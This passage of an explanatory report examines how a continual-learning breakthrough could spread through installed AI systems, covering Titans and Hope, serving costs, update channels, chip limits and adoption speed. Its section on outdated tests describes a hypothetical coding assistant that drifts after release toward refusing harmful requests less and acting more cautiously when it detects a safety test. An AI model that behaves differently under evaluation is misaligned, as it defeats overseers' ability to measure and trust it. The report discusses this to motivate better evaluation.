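Suppose the memory is a single weight that should match some number, and its error is the squared difference. The weight is 3, the right value is 5, θ is 0.1 and nothing carries over. The gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so the weight rises by 0.4, to 3.4. If the right value had been 3.1, a less surprising number, the weight would have risen by only 0.02, a twentieth as much.

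The largest version of Titans had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. It averaged 52.5% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. In another test, the model had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The best version succeeded 95% of the time, while three rival designs with compressed memories never succeeded. This is good evidence of a better memory for long texts, but it doesn't show that a model can get better at a job over months.

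An independent reproduction had mixed results. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design at small scale. The memory helped, raising a ranking score on a film recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.43, though an older model without it scored 0.45. They then froze the main network and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse.

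Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that the memory had changed while the frozen network kept feeding it information in the old form. If so, a developer can't attach a learning memory to a finished model and would have to train the two together. But their rebuild also fell short of the original on forecasting, so the failure could come from the rebuild rather than the idea.

### Hope

The second design, Hope, comes from the *Nested Learning* paper and lets different parts of the model learn at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only two speeds. Its attention layers adapt to every new token but keep nothing after the session, and the blocks that store its long-term knowledge never change in use. Hope replaces those blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast ones gain and lose information quickly, while the slow ones rarely change, so a slower block may still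 hold part of what a faster one has lost. Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that adjusts how it learns.

Behrouz and colleagues trained two sizes of the model from scratch, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. The transformer was better at recalling exact details from a short text, scoring 67% to 42% in one test.

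Their experiments on existing models matter more for a deployment overhang. They took two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, kept the attention layers and made the frozen blocks learn at different speeds. Because the converted models started with trained weights, they needed another 15 billion tokens of training, half as much text as the smallest Hope model needed from scratch.

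The converted models sorted questions into a growing list of categories, such as 77 kinds of query from bank customers. They did better than ordinary Llama models with the same extra training, and better than several earlier methods for continual learning. In another test, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translate both into English. The ordinary model scored far lower than when it learned each language separately. A converted model with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's scores from learning the languages separately.

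A fix of this kind might need weeks of retraining, but not a whole new model. Nobody has shown that it works at full size. The publication Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 770 times as many as the largest Hope model trained from scratch. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. In his view, a real learner would have to gather its own experience and work out what problem it was facing, and Google did not test whether Hope could pick up new skills in real settings. Hope's lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the work was enough.

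A newer method needs no change of layout. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), an open model with 27 billion weights received its own weights and its graded answers, identified why it was failing and edited the weights responsible. This raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. In one family of models, only the largest improved, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. If that pattern continues, the largest installed models would gain the most. Learning a job is much harder than making one successful edit, because it takes many edits that don't undo one another.

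### Who could afford it first

Learning in use is expensive if every user ends up with different weights. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. When users share the same weights, the company running the model can batch many requests and fetch the weights once to produce the next token for each. A fetch takes just as long for one request as for a batch of 1,000, but it yields one token instead of 1,000.

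Users with private weights can't share a batch. By Dwarkesh Podcast's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its chips only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once, and serving one person with private weights might be 100 or more times less efficient. If an ordinary user costs $5 a month to serve, that person would cost $500 or more. A large company avoids most of the penalty because its staff and agents can send thousands of requests at once to the same weights.

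A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the shared weights alone and adds a small set of new ones for each user. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and requests from different users can still share a batch. But each set can't hold much new information. Transformer compares these sets to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

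| What learns | Who shares it | Cost to serve | Who could get it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main model | Everyone | About the same as today | All users at once |
| A full copy for each company | Staff and agents of one company | Close to today's, if the company is busy enough | Large companies |
| A small add-on for each user | Nobody, though users share the main model | Close to today's | Individuals and small firms, for modest changes |
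| A full copy for each person | Nobody | 100 times as much or more | People with very valuable work |

One main model that learns from everybody fits the overhang scenario best, since its improvements would reach the whole installed base without raising the cost of serving it. But Patel thinks merging lessons from many copies may be harder than updating a single customer's copy. Companies may also refuse to let a developer train on their sessions, though he expects developers to offer discounts to those that agree and withhold their best models from those that don't. Pooling lessons would also let a bad one spread from one copy to all the others.

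Large companies may therefore get a strong version before ordinary users do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise predicts that private weights will reach ordinary chat users late, and suggests that companies might pay for a model that keeps learning from their code, documents and internal messages. A senior engineer costs $200,000 or more a year, so a company could justify spending a lot on computing for such a model.

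This order would speed up the spread for the first group, since uptake is almost immediate for agents already at work in companies. But each company's copy would have learned different things, so a single fault would be less likely to affect them all on the same day.

### The case for a gradual arrival

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that continual learning is a systems problem, not a learning problem. He thinks longer context windows, better retrieval and stronger reasoning will produce something that looks just like learning on the job. In his view, people have hardly tried giving models what they need to know. He had never given a model his full newsletter archive, for example, though an AI model estimated it at about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit into some context windows. He expected tools to handle context better in 2026, and models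 to seem to adapt rapidly in 2027.

If Lambert is right, memory will improve one feature at a time rather than through a single fix. Much of what looks like a missing ability would then be capability overhang, meaning the models could already do more if people gave them the right documents.

Patel also came to expect continual learning to arrive slowly, though he still thinks models need to learn. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) compares it to the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the context window. GPT-3 demonstrated this ability in 2020, and developers are still improving it. Patel expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years to reach the human level. He expected rivals to soon work out how the first version worked and copy it. He also expected the gains from use to shrink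 as more copies were deployed. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing new.

The first version might also be little more than a very long memory. It could recall everything a firm had told it without getting better at the work, because improving takes practice on that particular job and some way of knowing what went well. Such a system would be useful, but it would not set off Patel's five steps.

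These are good reasons to expect several smaller jumps instead of one huge one. They are less reassuring about any single jump, because the developer still chooses when to switch on the upgrade and how many people get it. The early, broken version gives useful warning only if someone studies how it changes while it is still weak.

### What learns in use so far

Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in August 2026 Patel still described it as not yet working, and three months later *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* still described the normal language model as "trained once and frozen".

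Continual learning is further along in narrow products than in general-purpose models. Law professor Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the coding company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day, while no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could learn from everyday use. Tab does much less than a general assistant, but it shows that a developer can already deliver new weights to its customers that often. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature from MVTec that helps image-recognition software in factories adapt when production changes.

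New companies are working on the general version. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His company exists to solve this problem, so his claim is better evidence of what people are trying than of how close they are to succeeding.

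### Tests that go out of date

Testing a model before release makes sense if customers then use the same model. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what happens if the model keeps learning after release. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security holes. After release, it learns from which suggestions users accept, reject or correct.

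Over six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at attacks. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of these users are legitimate, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies the customer, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. The original test results are now wrong, though nobody attacked the system and its developer never decided to change it.

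Safety training is especially vulnerable because it is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model that forgets old skills could also stop refusing harmful requests. There is also no known way to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, whereas a harmful document in a retrieval system can be deleted.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the problem in a formula. A system draws its answer from a probability distribution

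p(answer | z, x)

where x is the request and z is the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. In a fully frozen system z never changes, so a test at release samples from the same distribution that users will get. In a system that learns, z changes with experience and differs from one user to the next, so the test describes only the state on release day.

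This already happens in a mild form, since context windows and stored notes also change z. Long conversations, for example, can weaken a model's safeguards. But these effects end when the conversation ends or the user deletes the notes, whereas a change to the weights stays and can affect everything the model does.

Daily updates would also make test results out of date. If testing takes two weeks, the report describes a model that is 14 updates old. An inspector who comes once a quarter examines about one version in 90. How much this matters depends on how much each update changes the model, so the Oxford piece suggests setting limits on how far the model may drift from the version testers approved, and retesting it whenever it exceeds them. Wilf-Townsend adds that laws that single out models by the amount of computing used to train them could miss abilities the models gain later.

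Continual learning also makes systems harder to test before release, because months of experience at a company are hard to imitate in a laboratory. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this protects less if the model can learn the same things after deployment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as how it starts out. Testers would run copies through long simulated periods of use, some with ordinary users and some with hostile ones. At intervals they would switch off learning, so that the copy didn't learn from the test, and measure what it could do and how it tended to behave. They could then use the records to train a monitor to predict how a system already in use would change.

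Two obstacles could defeat attempts to predict a system's behaviour by simulation. Tiny differences in experience might grow until prediction fails, as they do in weather forecasting. The system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. Simulations can reveal a danger in a single run but can't rule one out, even after a thousand good runs.

Developers could make the problem easier by building systems that change less freely. They could limit how much experience a system builds up between tests, or have it stop learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. They could also store what it learns as plain text that inspectors can read. But if models learn better by updating their weights, developers that use only plain text may lose customers to competitors that allow weight updates.

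## Where AI is installed and how updates reach it

A fix reaches users when someone changes the model that handles their requests, or the software around it. For a chat app, the developer makes this change on its own servers. In other cases, a business customer, a phone maker or the owner of a downloaded copy has to make it, so some users can get a fix the day it comes out and others months later.

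| Channel | Size | Who controls the switch | How an update travels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion weekly users. Gemini app: 1 billion monthly users | The developer | The developer sends requests to a new model | Hours to days |
| Programming interface, floating alias | Google's interface: 32 billion tokens a minute, pinned versions included | The developer | The developer points the alias at a new model | The same day |
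| Programming interface, pinned version | Part of the same traffic | The business customer, until the old model retires | The customer tests the new model and changes its code | Weeks to months |
| Search | Google's AI Overviews: 2.5 billion monthly users | The search company | As in chat apps | 12 weeks in early 2025, now sometimes the same day |
| Office software | Microsoft 365 Copilot: 15 million paid seats in January 2026 | The software company, with some control for the customer's IT department | As in chat apps | Often the same day |
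| Phones | Apple: 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, many too old for its AI features | The phone maker and the phone's owner | A system update, or a change on the phone maker's servers | About four months to reach two-thirds of iPhones |
| Open-weight models | Unknown | Whoever runs the copy | A download | An hour or so, once the owner decides to do it |

The rows overlap heavily, so adding up the users would count many people several times. For example, a person with an iPhone may also use ChatGPT at home, Copilot at work and AI Overviews.

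### Chat apps

OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It had 900 million weekly users in February. ChatGPT gained 200 million of the new users in the two months before November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with ChatGPT's product lead. The Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and has passed a billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), but Google counts monthly users, which makes its figure look larger next to OpenAI's weekly one.

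The app on a customer's phone does little more than send and show messages. The model runs in a data centre, where other software routes each request to a model. To upgrade everybody, engineers load the new weights onto some of the machines, send those machines a small share of the requests, and raise the share until the old model gets none. Customers don't have to download anything and may not notice the change.

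On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began making GPT-5 the standard model for ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. Large organisations and universities followed about a week later. GPT-5 came with a router that could pass hard questions to a reasoning model without the user asking for one. Users had been able to select reasoning models for months, but few had done so. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Most free users still didn't use one on a given day, so even a change of default doesn't bring a new ability into every conversation.

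### Programming interfaces

A programming interface, or API, lets outside software send requests to a model and get answers back. Google's API alone carried nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2026, 40% more than three months earlier, according to Rijo. This figure can't be reliably converted into a number of people, because one customer may be a student and another an app with ten million users.

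Software that uses an API has to name a model. A floating alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the developer currently chooses, while a pinned version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" stays on one set of weights. Suppose two payroll companies build assistants on the same model, one using an alias and the other a pinned version. When the developer moves the alias, the first company's customers get the new model that day, possibly before anyone at the company knows. The second company's customers get it only after an engineer has tested it on real payroll questions and changed a line of code. How fast a fix would spread therefore depends a good deal on the split between aliases and pinned versions, which developers don't usually publish.

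A company can't avoid an upgrade forever by pinning a model version, because providers eventually retire old models. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI gave three months' notice in April 2025 when it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. These notice periods are far too long for retirements to force customers to adopt a fix within days.

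Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the developer can still change the machines and software that run it, so a pinned model's behavior can change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not changed the models. A better inference method could reach pinned customers the same way if the developer treated it as maintenance rather than as a new product with a new name.

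OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, and its customers choose which ones to use. Its *State of AI* (2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that reasoning models went from almost no share of the traffic at the start of 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Ordinary companies probably moved more slowly, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can switch models by editing a name. Reasoning models' share of requests was also likely smaller, because the study counts tokens and these models write more of them per answer. Even with both biases raising the figure, a very useful new type of model took most of a year to account for more than half of the traffic when nobody switched the customers automatically.

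### Search, office software and phones

Search has the largest audience of any AI channel. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and the conversational AI Mode has over a billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Most people who read the summaries come across them while searching, without ever having signed up for an AI product.

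The two features are also becoming harder to separate. Haynes (2026) describes in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* how Google is merging AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search into one product, and Rijo reports that agents will come to Search next. Summaries can mislead readers, but agents could also book flights or send messages, which would make the same audience a much more important part of the installed base.

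Google has become quicker at putting new models into Search. It announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and brought it to AI Overviews in the United States 12 weeks later. It put Gemini 3 into AI Mode on the day the model came out, 18 November 2025, but only for paying subscribers in the United States. A month later it released Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, cheaper model, and began making it the default in AI Mode worldwide the same day.

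These times are measured from the public launch, but Google finished the model earlier. Its engineers could test the model inside Search for weeks before the announcement. A developer that wanted to ship a fix three days after finding it would have to skip most of that work, so the same-day launches show how fast Google can switch models when the preparation is already done.

Office assistants reach fewer people, but they work with a company's documents and email. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2026, compared with more than 450 million for the office software as a whole. Many companies test a new version of Word for weeks before their staff get it, but Copilot's model runs on servers outside the company, so it can change without a new version of Word. Microsoft started adding GPT-5 to Copilot on the day OpenAI launched the model. Customers keep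 some control. When Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude as an alternative a few weeks later, a company's administrator had to turn it on.

Updates reach phones more slowly. Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, but only the newer ones can run its AI features. Part of that AI runs on the phone, and the owner has to accept a system update to get a major new version. Apple released iOS 18 in September 2024. Four months later, it was running on 68% of all iPhones and 76% of those introduced in the previous four years.

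Apple announced a much more capable version of its assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and admitted in March 2025 that it needed more time. Delivering the update wasn't the main cause of the delay. An assistant that acts inside other apps has to work with each app and with the owner's private data, and a better model solves only part of that problem. The scenario avoids this delay only where the scaffold is already in place and the fix makes it work better. Once Siri has a working scaffold with a model on remote servers, Apple could improve the model without waiting for users to update their phones.

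### Downloaded models

No company knows how many copies of open-weight models are running. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, and many people download a model and try it only once.

Downloading itself takes little time. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A connection of one gigabit per second could download them in about 67 minutes. A light fine-tune can come as a much smaller add-on file, which would take seconds.

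Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model decides when to update it, if ever. A hobbyist might install a fix the evening it appears, while a hospital that spent six months checking its copy may leave it alone for years. Nobody can push an update to either of them or take one back. However, many users of open-weight models rent access from a company that runs the model on its own servers, and that company can switch them to a new version as quickly as OpenAI can switch ChatGPT.

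Open-weight models also tend to get new abilities later than closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them four months behind the best closed models in June, and its *Data Insights* puts them six to seven months behind in hacking skills in October. Both figures are for complete new models. If a developer published the recipe for a fix, the owners of open models might need much less time to catch up, as s1's half-hour of training suggests.

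### What ordinary software shows

Web browsers offer the cleanest comparison of update methods because several browsers once used different ones at the same time. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used logs from Google's web servers to count which versions people were using. Google's Chrome checked for updates every few hours and installed them without asking. Three weeks after a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the latest version. Firefox, which asked its users, reached 85%. Apple's Safari, which depended on the computer's own update system, reached 53%, and Opera, which made people reinstall the whole browser, reached 24%.

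Duebendorfer worked for Google, and the four browsers had different users, so the update method may not explain the whole difference. But the browsers rank in the order one would expect from their update methods, and the gap between 97% and 24% is too large for the users alone to explain. Updates to hosted AI are even faster than Chrome's were in 2009, because a developer only has to change the servers, while Chrome had to download a file to each computer and wait for the owner to restart the browser.

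Security patches show that organisations can be slow to install even urgent updates. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers were already using. The patches were usually free, but organisations delayed because a patch can break other software and because they often didn't know which of their machines needed it.

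An AI upgrade could therefore take a day to reach the systems that find flaws, while patches for those flaws take weeks to reach the software that has them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of this gap with Firefox, which has over 200 million users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, access to security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It could not do the same to Chrome. The researchers ran the test offline, so it measures what the model can do to a browser in a sandbox, not how many real users an attacker would compromise.

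### A few models under many products

On 7 August 2025, the same new model family appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, Microsoft's office software and GitHub's coding assistant. One company's model made all of these products better or worse, though customers see them as separate products from different companies.

Google's position is similar. Gemini powers the Gemini app, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's API, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would also be based on Gemini. A bank that bought assistants from a software company, a phone maker and a start-up to avoid depending on a single supplier could find that all three send their requests to the same supplier.

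Models with the same name don't always share weights. Google sells large and small Gemini models, and a custom version for search may differ from the one in the app. A fix would have to work on each of them, and new weights for the large model wouldn't improve the small one. A change to the training recipe or the scaffold would be easier to carry over than the weights, but the developer would still need to retrain or test each version.

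Competition limits how far a fix spreads at first. If OpenAI found one, Google's products would not have it within days. Reasoning models took about four months to spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek. In its first week, a fix could therefore upgrade roughly one developer's own products and those of the companies that build on its models. For the largest developers, these products already reach more than a billion people.

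According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an Epoch AI analysis, much of the world's AI computing power belongs to organisations other than frontier labs and runs image generators, robots, biology models and video recommenders. An algorithmic fix for language models would not improve most of these systems.

### The brake of computing capacity

A provider can switch users to the upgraded model in a day, but it also needs enough chips to run that model. Whether the supply of chips slows the spread depends on how much more computing each task needs after the fix.

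Let the developer's current load be 1 and its total capacity K. The fix makes each task cost c times as much, and the developer upgrades a share f of all tasks. The tasks it leaves alone cost 1 − f and the upgraded ones cost c × f, so

(1 − f) + c × f ≤ K

f ≤ (K − 1) / (c − 1)

Suppose the developer has 30% more capacity than it needs, so K is 1.3, and the fix makes each task use ten times as much capacity. Then 1 + 9f can't exceed 1.3, so f, the share of tasks that get the fix, is at most 0.3 / 9, or about 3%, even though the fix works on every task.

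| Cost of a task after the fix | Share of tasks the developer can upgrade at once |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 100% |
| 1.3 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 30% |
| 10 times | 3.3% |
| 15 times | 2.1% |
| 40 times | 0.8% |

Chip capacity doesn't limit the rollout of a fix that needs no extra computation. If the new weights are the same size as the old ones and give better answers of the same length, they run on the same chips at the same speed. Load would rise later if people liked the upgrade and brought more work. With 30% more capacity than it currently uses, the developer could handle 30% more tasks before running short.

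Toolformer and the reasoning models showed that both types of fix are realistic. A fix that lets a model work for weeks would probably be expensive. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter's study, reports that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat request.

Long tasks take a lot of compute for another reason too. An agent that has been working for hours has a lot of text in its context window, and the chips have to process that text and keep fetching the results from memory as they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. With requests of 8,000 tokens, they could write 20 billion tokens a second. With requests of 128,000 tokens, they could write only 500 million, so each token takes 40 times as much chip time (last row of the table).

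### How much capacity is there?

The 30% reserve is an invented figure, and the real one depends on whether it is measured for the whole world or for one company. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all AI providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. With eight input tokens for every output token, that would be around 560 million output tokens a second. The chips in the estimate could produce about 36 times that many if requests were short. If every request became as long as an agent's, the same chips could not quite keep up with today's traffic. These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but companies also need chips for training, and the best closed models may be larger than Kimi K2.6.

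The world therefore seems to have plenty of capacity for better chat but very little for turning every chat into a long agent job. A single developer can be much shorter of chips than the world as a whole. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which a company with a lot of idle chips would have no reason to do. Growth would also use up a developer's 30% reserve in about ten weeks if its traffic grew at the rate of Google's API, 40% in three months.

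New chips would ease the capacity limit, but not within the days or weeks that matter here. In the worked example, upgrading every task raises the load to ten times its current level, so the developer needs 7.7 times its present capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, so reaching that level would take about 20 months. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds faster growth for agent work, mostly because newer chips suit it better, which would shorten the time to 16 months. Both figures hold only if customers bring no more work in the meantime, but the available measures of demand have been growing about tenfold a year.

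*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips built from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many chips manufacturers could build from the expected supply of the fast memory they need, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. If all of those chips ran today's best models day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

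If the lower figures were spread evenly over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each person would get between 5 and 23 hours of work a week from a top agent. If only a fifth of the chips were available for this, the share Li and Bye use for paid work in their revenue estimate, each person would get between 1 and 5 hours. So by the end of 2027 there will probably be enough chips for the best models to do a short daily job for everyone, but not to run an agent nonstop for each person. Data centres may also take longer to build than the chips.

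### Who gets the upgrade first

A developer short of chips can free up capacity by moving tasks to a smaller model. If it moves half of its tasks to a model that needs a tenth as much compute, those tasks take up 5% of the original load instead of 50%, and the developer can upgrade about 8% of all tasks instead of 3%. Epoch AI expects something like this in any shortage, with prices rising for the largest models and everyday users shifting to smaller ones. The developer could also temporarily use chips meant for training.

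If tasks were spread evenly among ChatGPT's users, three per cent would still be 40 million people. ChatGPT has more than twice that many paying customers, so a developer that rationed capacity by price would probably run out before it reached any free users.

The highest bidders would mostly be companies with valuable work. Epoch AI mentions reports that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which is more than many people pay for AI in a year. These companies are also the most likely to already have agents working with access to code, internal systems and money, so a chip shortage would do little to slow the installed systems that take up updates fastest.

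## How fast people and firms change what they do with AI

Having a better model is different from doing something new with it, and months or years can pass between the two. Take an invented property-management firm whose AI assistant drafts replies to tenants. After an algorithmic fix, the same assistant could handle a repair from start to finish: compare quotes, book a plumber, check that the tenant is happy and pay the bill. The firm has this ability from the moment the developer switches it on, but its tenants won't see any difference until the owner gets through four delays:

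- Noticing. The owner has to find out that the assistant can do more than it could last week.
- Trying. She gives it a dripping tap and watches what happens.
- Redesigning the work. One employee keeps the repair histories in his head, and nobody has written down which plumbers are reliable or what a repair should cost. The assistant needs all this in a form it can read, and the staff need a routine for the cases it can't handle.
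- Granting permission. She lets it book and pay without asking her first.

Noticing an upgrade and trying it might take an afternoon. A large company can take years to redesign its work, and some owners will never grant permission. Someone who only wants better answers from a chat app needs neither the redesign nor the permission.

### Who changes on the first day

Suppose a fix reaches a billion users. 20% of them have tasks it affects, and 10% of that group already let their AI act without approval.

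affected at once = users reached × share with affected tasks × share who let the AI act alone

= 1 billion × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 million

Another 180 million people have tasks that the fix affects but still require the AI to get their approval. If 5% of those remaining drop that requirement each month, 9 million will do so in the first month and about 83 million in the first year. Adding the roughly 20 million who changed on the first day brings the total after a year to 103 million. These figures are invented, but they show why an average adoption rate can mislead, since uptake would jump at first and then climb slowly.

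The size of the jump depends heavily on how many people let their AI act alone. For firms in 2025, 10% was probably too high. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the use of AI agents was in single-digit percentages in nearly all business functions, and many of those agents presumably still had to ask before acting. If 1% of people let their AI act alone, the fix would affect 2 million people at once.

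### The case for slow spread

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case of slow redesign in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

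Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

A firm that puts a stronger model into an old routine is like the factory owner who kept the belts. But part of the delay in electrification came from owners having little reason to scrap working steam engines and buildings. An algorithmic fix needs no new building. The fix also reaches some firms that have already rearranged their work around AI, which are more like a factory where every machine already has its own motor and all the motors become more powerful at once.

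Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the making of products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but products can spread only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and they spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that knows this will reasonably be slow to adopt the next tool.

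This argument is strong for new permissions but much weaker for existing ones. A bank might spend a year deciding whether to let an AI agent handle customer refunds. If the agent uses a floating alias, which always points to the developer's current choice of model, the bank has already made that decision by the time the fix arrives. Its caution slows the upgrade only if its rules require a new review whenever the model changes.

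Executives' accounts also suggest that having AI changes little at first. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was just 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

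OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a similar explanation after meeting other finance chiefs in Davos. *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) quotes her view that they are convinced about AI but that deployment depends on financial returns, clean data and simpler systems. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in blaming its customers' systems rather than its product. But the property manager does lack clean data and simpler systems, and a better model only partly supplies them.

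### The case for fast spread

People adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults under 65 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, and found that nearly 40% had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about 20% after three years.

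Stanford HAI likewise reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, ahead of both. The same report ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%, so the 53% can hardly be a world average on the same measure. The report is better evidence that adoption was fast than it is for any exact figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores price and how much people use the technology. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Most people also used it rarely. Bick and colleagues themselves estimated that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The executives' 1.5 hours would be just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

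However, the point about price also supports fast spread. Generative AI spread quickly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections, and a fix to an existing assistant would require even less of them. The point about intensity is harder to answer, because reorganising a job around a chatbot takes much longer than trying one once.

Uptake might also be sudden because quality has to pass a threshold. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, writes in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that a technology can spread quickly, and feel sudden, once it reaches a certain quality. The essay makes this point in one sentence, but some arithmetic shows how it could happen.

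Suppose a repair takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole repair right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

An assistant that gets 90% of steps right is useless for this job, because the owner would spend her day fixing its mistakes. At 99% it might be worth using. A fix that moved every copy from 90% to 99% would give everyone who can accept a one-in-ten failure rate a reason to start using it in the same week, whereas a gradual improvement would have reached them at different times.

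People who can't tolerate the remaining failure rate would keep waiting, so uptake would be fastest where mistakes do little harm. People would also need time to find out about the improvement. Someone who watched her AI assistant fail at a repair in March may not test it again until somebody tells her to.

### What the surveys count

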